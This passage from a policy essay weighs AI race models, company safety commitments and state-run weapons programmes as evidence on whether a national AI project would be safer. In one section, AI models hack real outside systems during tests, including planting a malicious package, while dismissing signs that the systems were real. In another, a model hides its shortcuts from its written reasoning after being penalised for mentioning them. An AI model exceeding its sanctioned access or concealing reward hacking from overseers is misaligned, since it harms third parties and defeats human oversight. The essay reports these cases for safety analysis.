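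If the mergers had left enmity at 0.5, the risk would have fallen to 0.67. Merging five teams into two therefore lowers the risk only if enmity less than doubles.

The result is slightly different when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety, ε, then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, but the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the 1/*N* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* is μ/(*eN*). The table gives the average risk in all three cases.

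| What the teams know | Five companies, *e* = 0.5 | Two national projects, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Only their own | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Everyone's | 0.83 | 0.83 |

This comparison shows that a merger can remove competitors and still leave the danger almost unchanged. The figures are not forecasts. If μ were 2, the risks with public information would fall to about 0.45 for the companies and 0.42 for the national projects.

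It is hard to say how much enmity a merger would add. The example gives all five companies the same enmity, but an American developer may already mind losing to a Chinese company more than to a domestic one, in which case some of the hostility between national projects already exists. On the other hand, Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and profit when it does well, which lowers their enmity towards it. Two armed forces would not own shares in each other's projects. Armstrong and colleagues recommend both merging teams and building trust between nations, but merging teams under military command might make nations trust each other less.

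### What the model leaves out

A team with no rivals would be perfectly safe in this model, because it would have no reason to be less careful. Real organisations also make mistakes because of overconfidence, poor management or political deadlines. A single project would still have these problems, so the model probably exaggerates how much a merger would help.

The teams also choose their level of safety only once. They can't learn how to make AI safer as they go, sign an agreement or obey a regulator. Only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in the summer of 2026 several developers' models broke into outside systems before any developer had won.

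Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that rivalry can make a company slower to release a product, because it may wait to learn from its rivals' mistakes. But being first is sometimes so profitable that companies release too early.

The 2013 model also leaves out luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets a slightly weaker competitor win some of the time. Teams then compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn they are close. Unless a small lead nearly decides the race, the first effect is stronger, so public information is safer than private information.

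### Rivals that can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make a bigger change to the model and reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. If the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

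When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, neither has reason to race, and the leader goes only a limited distance beyond what is known to be safe before pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies may settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects the other to do.

AI executives often talk as if they were in this intermediate position. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei said he would prefer that, but he thought an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In September Amodei called for slower development to let safety research catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

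Secrecy increases the risk here, although it reduced the risk in the 2013 model. If a company can hide its newest AI model for a while, it can build up a lead before its rival can respond, so breaking a mutual slowdown becomes more tempting. Teams in the 2013 model chose only once, so knowing that a rival was close could only make a team less careful. When companies can respond to each other, this knowledge also lets each one check that the other is holding back.

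*Racing to Ruin* is less encouraging about companies that can't check on each other. In that case, each company can stop only once, and stopping is permanent. If news of a rival's stop travels too slowly, it's possible that neither company will ever stop, which makes a disaster certain. The same can happen if each company doubts that the other is rational enough to stop.

That paper also finds that competing companies, even with the best information, always develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. But a merger would not eliminate the risk of disaster, because a monopolist still accepts some risk for profit. A state-run project might accept some for military advantage.

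Both results depend on the companies knowing how dangerous their technology is. If one thinks the risk is small, it will race even if its more worried rival wants to slow down. The companies also count only their own lost profits, so they might accept a level of risk that the public would reject.

### How much one company can do alone

If restraint is possible, it matters whether a single careful company can start it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power between serving customers, safety and research on more capable AI. The companies start with AI that can automate the engineering of AI models and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company has more of it when it reaches each new level of ability.

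A company deciding whether to slow down by a month counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because its two rivals bear the rest. Slowing down would also reduce its chance of winning a valuable commercial prize. With Gan's numbers, a delay must remove 33 times as much risk to be worthwhile for a racing company as it would under a rule that bound all three companies.

| Arrangement | Time taken (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
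|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 15 | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies, common rule with at most a year's delay | 30 | 47% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 55 | 12% |
| Three companies, common rule | 69 | 6% |

These figures start from an assumption that three racing companies would take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the value of arriving early so that the companies in the model choose that speed. The model shows how strong the competitive motive would have to be to explain such a race, and how much a rule might achieve, but it therefore can't show that real companies race.

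Under the common rule in the last row, the companies would put just 0.06% of their computing into making AI more capable, which is closer to a halt than to any state-run project designed to win. A project that accepted at most a year's delay would still have a 47% chance of catastrophe. The model covers only one country's companies, and a government worried about a foreign rival might not accept even a year's delay.

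When Gan raises the share of computing that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%, because the companies use some of the extra safety to go faster. This is a problem for the White House Accord, under which auditors check companies' safety controls but nobody limits their speed.

If one company adopts the common rule alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more optimistic in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, a company that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. But they also find that with enough competitors, companies keep racing even when each expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because dropping out would give up the chance of winning without protecting them from a disaster.

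Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also argue that a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work. Such a project wouldn't need a monopoly, and it would differ sharply from a race to AGI like the one the US-China Commission proposed.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and responded to what their opponent had just done. Players in a game have no staff who might resign and no customers to lose, so this is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that the most careless competitor may be one that is struggling to keep up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states,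 the laggard's behaviour depends on how hostile it is to the leader. If it is only moderately hostile, it leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company changing its behaviour because of competition. In September 2023 it became the first AI company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of ability and the precautions each required. If a model was about to reach a new level before the precautions were ready, Anthropic would stop developing and releasing models until they were.

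Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's main reason is that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

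Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, in two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build such a model, it would delay for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay if all its competitors with such models had strong safety measures that it had not yet matched.

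These conditions closely resemble the models. The first ties safety to the size of the leader's advantage, as Armstrong and colleagues did with Δ/*e*, and the second is Fudenberg and Koh's conditional restraint. Anthropic makes no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind. The 2013 model gives the highest risk in that situation, which is also likely because open models are only about three months behind the best closed ones.

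Competition may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a race it expected. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three other reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached a dangerous level. The US government had become less interested in AI safety. And one company alone might be unable to take some of the strictest precautions, such as security good enough to stop the most capable intelligence agencies.

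In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point to another flaw in the old policy. Reaching a new level could force a costly pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit that it had reached one. They also doubt that the company would ever have paused. Since the second version of the policy, a footnote had allowed it to relax its precautions if a competitor without similar ones was about to reach the same level.

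Anthropic gave up less in practice than the headlines implied. It kept all its existing precautions and added regular public reports on the risks of its models, including some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund came to think the change was better than leaving in place a promise the company would break. But they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies, eleven of which have similar frameworks, will weaken their own promises without adding any reports.

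A state-run project would have no domestic rivals, but its tests would be just as ambiguous, and a foreign competitor could give its leaders the same reason to drop a promise to pause.

### The November statement

Critics of Anthropic cited the withdrawn promise nine months later. On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns the world about AI that improves itself while trying to be the first to build it. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

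The number of signatures shows how widely people distrust the company, but not whether it has become less careful. Some signers are safety researchers and others want AI to advance faster, so they probably had different objections.

The accusation of racing is easier to assess because it fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which Anthropic depends on self-improving AI to keep up with its rivals. Competition seems to be pushing Anthropic towards something it considers dangerous.

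A government project wouldn't necessarily act differently from private companies. The one Aschenbrenner describes would also automate AI research, whereas one under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would limit such work. Whether a project limits it depends more on the project's goal and who can overrule its managers than on who owns it.

### Break-ins during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had hacked into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error gave the test environment internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library.

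In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their goals recklessly and dismissed signs that the systems were real. It found no evidence that they had tried to hide their actions. Models from other companies did similar things. CNN reported one case in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had also got into real companies' systems.

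One Thousand Means may be partly right to blame competition for these incidents. A company in a hurry is more likely to set up a test badly, and customers pay for AI agents that finish their tasks, which could lead developers to train models that are too persistent. But there is no public evidence that haste caused the configuration error.

Several companies could have had the same problem because they are under similar commercial pressure, or because they train similar models with similar methods. Telling these explanations apart would require a developer that used the same methods without the pressure, and none exists at the frontier.

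A state laboratory that hired the same researchers would probably start with equally reckless models. It could test them on computers with no outside connection, but so could a company. Its main advantage would be that a single project has to learn each lesson only once, while rival companies may each have to learn it separately unless they warn each other.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's behaviour in the same months is the best evidence that companies can slow down despite competition. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), the company announced a two-week pause on 18 August in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October.

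In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff must also make a safety case, as Hastings-Woodhouse wanted in a state project, and pass a review before a model moves from research to use by employees or the public.

No law required either pause, and OpenAI's rivals were free to carry on. The 2013 model can't explain these pauses, because in it a team that stops while its competitors continue loses. Fudenberg and Koh can explain them more easily, since a leader that fears a disaster has its own reason to wait.

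But a pause of eleven days is short compared with a lead of several months. The slowdown under Gan's common rule lasts more than four years. OpenAI also stopped in September only after something had gone wrong, which is much easier to justify to staff and investors than stopping as a precaution. And it was about to sign the White House Accord, so it may have had political reasons to look careful.

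A government in charge of the only American project could have stopped all frontier work in the country without worrying about losing customers. But it might have been slower to admit the problem, because a classified project could keep a pause secret. A company can hardly do that when it has to explain the pause to its investors and customers.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, just over a week after the second pause ended, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why.

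OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and that their dismissal had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers reject this and say OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, although dealing with METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that what OpenAI had told staff about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

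Outsiders don't know what information the researchers shared, so they can't tell which account is right. Competition could play a part in either. A company with close rivals has more reason to punish leaks, even if it doesn't want to silence anyone, and more reason to resent staff who help outsiders find faults that could delay a product. Neither possibility proves that OpenAI became less careful, but a company will find fewer problems if its researchers are afraid to report them.

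A state-run project would handle far more secret information and could prosecute people who disclosed it. The three researchers were able to tell their story to the press, and other AI developers could hire them. If the country had only one project, a safety researcher who lost a job there would have nowhere else to do the same work.

### Safety research that companies publish

Companies do help their rivals in some ways. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reported that in one training run it had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning, in its written reasoning, that it was taking a shortcut. The model then mentioned shortcuts much less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from about 11% to 36%. Other developers can now avoid the same mistake, and Google gained no obvious commercial advantage by telling them.

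Some cooperation is more formal. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information on safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that few details of the arrangement are public. He wants companies to go further by sharing reports of accidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause together if a model proves too dangerous. Like Ball, he also wants the government to ease companies' fear of competition law.

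Felstead also points to an old promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other project that shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. This would replace competition with cooperation without a government order. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and it has not yet publicly made that decision.

The case for a "race to the top" is best supported on publishing safety methods, since other companies did copy Anthropic's framework. A company gives up little by publishing them. Giving up time is a much bigger sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to do that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evidence on how well the companies' voluntary measures work in the long term is limited.

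A state-run project with a large lead could afford to give up more time, but it would probably publish less.

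## Are state-run programmes safer?

Governments have run nuclear and biological weapons programmes for more than 80 years, so the claim that a state would build dangerous AI more carefully than companies would can be checked against their record. Economists and political scientists have also compared nuclear reactors, hospitals and water systems under different owners. Their studies cover thousands of sites rather than a few disasters.

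### What a contract leaves out

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor. Their main example is a prison. If a contract could specify everything the government wanted, it wouldn't matter who ran the prison. But a contractor can often hire fewer or cheaper guards without breaking the contract, even though this makes the prison more dangerous.

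In their model, a prison manager can work on cutting costs, which also harms quality, or on improving quality. A private contractor controls the prison, so it can cut costs without permission and keep all the savings. To profit from improving quality, it has to persuade the government to pay more, and the two split the gain equally. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change. The government can also replace the manager and keep part of the idea's value, so the manager gets less than half of the gain.

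A private contractor keeps cutting costs until another dollar of effort saves only a dollar, ignoring the harm to quality. A public manager cuts costs too little and also invents fewer improvements than the contractor.

An example with invented numbers shows when public or private control does better. Suppose *e* units of effort spent on cutting costs save 10√*e*, and *i* units spent on improving quality add 10√*i* in value. The government can get half the value of a public manager's ideas without the manager. They split the other half equally, so the manager receives a quarter of the gain. The table shows the total benefit to society minus the effort.

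| Harm to quality per dollar saved | Private contractor | Public manager |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 33.8 | 17.9 |
| 80 cents | 3.8 | 11.4 |

The contractor is better until the harm reaches about 63 cents per dollar saved. AI could easily be past that point, because skipping a week of safety tests saves a company little compared with the damage an escaped model could do. Specifying the safety of an unbuilt model in a contract is also much harder than specifying the number of guards in a prison. Hart and colleagues note that a regulation works like an incomplete contract, so a safety law would leave similar gaps.

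But AI safety also depends on inventing new methods, which is what the public manager does worst. The main version of the model assumes a government that wants only what is good for society, but a government determined to beat China might approve the shortcuts itself. The model also covers services that only the government buys, whereas AI companies have other customers, who can leave.

### Reactors under market pressure

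From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that compete to sell electricity. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. The new owners had no such guarantee, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes over the same period at reactors the utilities kept. This removes the effect of industry-wide trends. For example, if malfunctions fell by 30% at the sold reactors and by 20% at the rest, Hausman would attribute only the difference to the sales.

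Safety improved after the sales, while the reactors produced more electricity. Hausman (2014) reports fewer unplanned changes in power, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure for workers. This is probably because a reactor earns a great deal, but only while it is running, so its owner wants to avoid faults that would shut it down.

The improvement may have been small or non-existent. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman has published a reply. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither finds that market pressure made it worse.

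Investors owned most of the utilities too, so Hausman's study mostly compares two kinds of private incentive and provides little evidence about state ownership. Its main lesson for AI may be about regulators. Hausman thinks the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, since a company would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe. A similar power over AI companies would make carelessness expensive for them, as Anthropic found when the government took Fable 5 off the market.

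That incentive is weaker for a company that earns little from its current model and has staked its future on the next one. Similarly, Hausman says owners of reactors close to retirement may skip repairs. Research described by the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that financial pressure was associated with poor safety records in deregulated industries, especially airlines and railways, but it was unclear which caused the other.

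### Public plants that break the rules

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) directly compared public and private operators under two American laws that apply to both. Their Clean Air Act records covered 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. Their Safe Drinking Water Act records covered 4,277 water utilities (89% public) from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for factors such as site size, past violations and local poverty.

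| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air-pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of air-pollution rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Unsafe or improperly treated water | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Missed water tests or reports | 29% more violations | Yes |
| Fine for breaking air-pollution rules | 20% less likely | Yes |
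| Any penalty for breaking air-pollution rules | 1% less likely | No |
| Formal action over water violations | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are small in absolute terms. Public ownership raised the yearly chance of breaching air-pollution rules by about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, from many industries, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

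They attribute the pattern to the politics of one government punishing another. A fine on a public hospital comes out of the budget for serving the people the regulator is meant to protect, and a regulator can hardly close a town's only water supply. Public managers may also need politicians' approval to raise money for repairs, and can ask those politicians for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then got Congress to exempt the dam.

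Konisky and Teodoro quote the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, who warned in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". The statistics don't test this explanation directly. Public hospitals and utilities may simply take on harder work that private ones avoid. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, also suggest that motives other than money may make some managers respond more strongly to a regulator.

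A national AI laboratory would be very hard to punish, because no competitor could take over its work and the president would probably regard it as vital to national security. The FRONTIER Act would let a regulator fine Anthropic $10 million a day, but the Department of War faces no comparable threat.

### The Manhattan Project's calculations

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The explosion would be hot enough to make some nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe calculated that it could not. Teller and two colleagues later analysed the problem in more detail and found that at any temperature, hot air would lose more energy as radiation than fusion could supply.

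The Manhattan Project's work on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere is the best historical example of a weapons programme taking an extreme risk seriously. The scientists raised the danger themselves, in wartime, and worked on it before anyone tested a bomb. But their detailed report, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", is dated August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, and it recommended more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundation". Secrecy kept physicists outside the project from checking the calculation, and no independent body decided how small the chance of ignition had to be before a test could go ahead.

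The same weapons programme later made a serious miscalculation. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test in the Pacific, designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it produced extra fusion fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The small group of experts had not been obviously careless, but they had overlooked a reaction, and secrecy left few other people in a position to notice.

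Two men at Los Alamos died after slips of the hand during experiments on the same plutonium core. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working alone at night, dropped a metal brick onto the core. The brick reflected neutrons back into the core and started a burst of fission, and Daghlian died of radiation sickness 25 days later. The laboratory tightened its rules. Nine months after Daghlian's accident, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell around the core when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later.

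Japan had already announced its surrender before the two fatal accidents at Los Alamos, so the wartime deadline can't fully explain them. The laboratory set its own safety rules, and experienced staff could ignore them in front of colleagues. It moved such experiments to remote control only after the second death. An outside inspector might have insisted on that after the first.

Speed and secrecy mattered more than public safety at the first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico in July 1945. Truman wanted a result before he met Stalin at Potsdam. The Army did not warn people living nearby, and told the press that an ammunition store had exploded. Families downwind did not know to stay indoors or to avoid drinking rainwater that might contain fallout.

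### A regulator that promoted the industry

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the bomb programme in 1947. From 1954 it also had to encourage private nuclear power and regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later inherited the safety work, and its *Our History* says the AEC aimed to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry.

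Critics increasingly doubted that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could both promote nuclear power and regulate it. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes a triangle made up of the electric utilities, the AEC and a congressional committee friendly to both. Each had reasons to keep the arrangement going. Opponents said the AEC was too secretive and played down reasonable worries about accidents.

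The biggest dispute was over the emergency systems that keep a reactor's core cool if its normal cooling fails. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the AEC's standards, and in January 1972 the agency opened public hearings that lasted about 18 months and produced some 20,000 pages of testimony. Activists accused the AEC of hiding its own engineers' doubts and intimidating staff who disagreed. The hearings damaged the agency's reputation, but they also led to stricter rules, which the AEC, unusually, applied to reactors it had already licensed.

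Other parts of the government helped force the change. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had to assess the environmental effects of new reactors itself instead of relying on the utilities' reports. That year its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told nuclear companies not to expect the agency to fight the industry's political and commercial battles. The AEC also recruited the engineer Norman Rasmussen to estimate the chance and consequences of a major reactor accident (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

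Congress finally separated regulation from research and development in a law that President Gerald Ford signed in October 1974. Two new agencies, one for each job, took over in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

There is some evidence that closer scrutiny made reactors safer. Benson finds that a 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents once the reactor was running. The average review lengthened from 21 months before the 1971 ruling to 46 months for reactors under review when it was issued. If the relationship held over so large an increase, there would be about 27% fewer incidents. Benson warns that the data don't prove that the longer reviews caused the improvement.

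In this case the AEC was regulating private companies, so its failure is evidence about conflicts of interest rather than public ownership. A government that bought half of every AI company, as Senator Sanders proposes, would have a similar conflict even if it ran no laboratory.

### Contamination at Hanford

Congress removed only part of the AEC's conflict of interest. The new regulator licensed private power plants, but the government's weapons plants stayed under the agency responsible for production. The consequences were worst at Hanford, in Washington State, where the government made plutonium.

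Workers at Hanford extracted plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine-131. The iodine settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's thyroid glands. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest precaution was to let the fuel cool before dissolving it. During the war, the plant cut the cooling time to deliver plutonium sooner. It released more than 700,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 in its early years, most of it in 1945.

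The Green Run of December 1949 is harder to excuse than the earlier shortened cooling, which might be defended as a wartime necessity. Hanford deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, because the Air Force wanted to test instruments for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. Waiting the more usual 90 days would have cut the iodine about 600-fold. The experiment released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine over towns and farms, compared with about 15 from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a private power plant in Pennsylvania. The public did not learn of the Green Run until 1986.

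It is hard to say how many people this harmed. A federally funded study of 3,440 people exposed as children found no link between their estimated dose and thyroid disease. But nobody had that evidence in 1949, and families did not know about the iodine, so they could not choose to avoid local milk.

Private companies ran Hanford throughout, first DuPont and then General Electric. But the government set the production targets, paid the bills, kept the radioactive releases secret and decided what was safe, so changing the contractor would have made little difference. For the same reason, a state-run AI project would lose the safety benefits of private ownership if officials both set the deadlines and judged the risks, even with its researchers still on Anthropic's or OpenAI's payroll.

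Congress later tried to fix this without putting weapons plants under the civilian regulator. In 1988 it created an independent board to examine the plants' safety, but the board can only make recommendations. The Energy Department can also fine some contractors, and may raise or lower a fine by up to half depending on how promptly they correct the problem. This gives contractors a reason to admit problems, but it helps less when the department's own schedule causes the danger.

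### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter, failed to record this properly, and restarted the machinery without it.

Private laboratories make mistakes like this too, but the cover-up that followed is harder to imagine without a state programme. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons, so it could not admit what the laboratory did. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated medical records. Doctors had to treat the outbreak without knowing how their patients had caught the disease.

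An American and Russian team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson established the cause only in the 1990s. The team mapped where victims had been and showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died along the same line as far as 50 kilometres away. Tissue samples preserved by two local pathologists helped to show that victims had inhaled the spores.

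Secrecy made the Sverdlovsk accident worse after the filter failed, and kept other laboratories from learning from it. The example is extreme because the programme was illegal and the government was a dictatorship. An American AI laboratory would operate in a country with elections, courts and a much freer press. But democratic governments have also hidden accidents, and people near the Hanford nuclear site waited much longer for the truth than people near the Sverdlovsk laboratory did.

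### The Pentagon's preference for speed

The US military set out its view of the trade-off between speed and safety in AI in a strategy memo published on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Pete Hegseth signed the memo, the same one in which he told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which in AI usually means getting a system to do what people intend.

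Hegseth wants AI companies' latest models in military use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials are to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it, how it affects missions and how "objective" it is, but the published text does not require them to count accidents or failures.

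Hegseth tells staff to remove "blockers" to activities including data sharing, testing and certification. That could mean making tests faster or doing fewer of them.

The memo is about adopting AI, not building it. A department can adopt commercial models quickly and still train its own with care, and an army has some reason to think that falling behind could get soldiers killed. But this department is the one most likely to oversee a national project, and its stated priority resembles the attitude that supporters of such a project want to remove from the industry. In the memo, Hegseth also favours competition among small teams over central planning, so he would apparently recreate some of the race inside the government.

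### What carries over to AI

Secrecy, deadlines and self-regulation explain more of these cases than ownership does. Private AI companies already have all three to some degree, since they guard trade secrets, race to release models and mostly judge their own safety. But a company's deadlines come partly from customers and investors, whom the state can overrule. If the state sets the deadline, someone inside the government has to be able to refuse it.

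Aschenbrenner's project would make this difficult, because the administration racing China would also decide, in secret, whether its AI was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a national project without enough caution could damage security more than leaving AI to companies would. She proposes a board with authority from Congress to forbid a training run, which would address the AEC's problem. She also wants stronger legal protection for staff who report what they reasonably believe is a danger, which would have helped the engineers at the 1972 hearings.

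The technical lessons carry over less well to AI. Bethe could use known physics to calculate that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but no equation shows whether a more capable AI model will try to escape. The statistical studies are limited because they concern familiar equipment and detailed rules. An operator that submits its water tests on time may still be poor at handling a danger nobody has seen before.

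Plutonium also stays where it is unless someone moves it. An accident with it can kill a person in the room or contaminate a valley, while an AI model that escaped could copy itself to other computers before anyone noticed. A state laboratory with strong physical security might be better at preventing an escape, but a cover-up like the one at Sverdlovsk would do far more harm, because other countries would lose the few hours they had to respond.

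### Disasters are a biased sample

Hanford and Sverdlovsk are famous because they went wrong, and a list of state disasters can't show how often state programmes fail. If two of 10 state programmes and five of 100 private ones ended in disaster, the private list would be longer, but a state programme would be four times as likely to end in disaster. A fair comparison would also have to count the programmes that ran without disaster, which get little attention.

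A critic of private industry could make an equally grim list. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant majority-owned by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Even the comparison between Hanford and Three Mile Island is unfair, because Hanford was a weapons factory that released radioactive iodine in normal operation, while Three Mile Island was a power station with a strong containment building.

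Secrecy biases the record of state-run programmes in both directions. Governments can hide failures for decades, so the known cases may understate the danger, but they also classify precautions that worked. The world's survival is also weak evidence of how large a risk the Manhattan Project took, because nobody would have been left to record the result if the atmosphere had caught fire in 1945.

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme is the best evidence that a state-run programme can be safe. It has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident, although it is a secretive military organisation that largely regulates itself. Hyman Rickover, who ran it for three decades, personally interviewed its officers and demanded reports of minor faults. Its directors now serve eight-year terms, so they have to deal with the results of their decisions, and its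 crews live close enough to the reactors that an accident would endanger them.

The Navy's record with nuclear reactors shows that a state can run a dangerous technology extremely well. But its reactors stay in service for decades, which gives engineers time to find a design's faults and train people to handle them. Frontier AI developers replace their best models within months, and a state project meant to beat China would be under pressure to replace them even faster.

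## Secrecy, theft and outside scrutiny

Weapons programmes keep secrets mainly to stop rivals from copying their work, and Aschenbrenner's case for a state-run AI project depends most on the need to prevent such copying. If Chinese spies can copy an American company's best model whenever they like, the company's lead over China is worth little. A government could probably guard a model better than a company can, but the same secrecy would shut out many of the people who might notice that the model was dangerous.

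### Five levels of security

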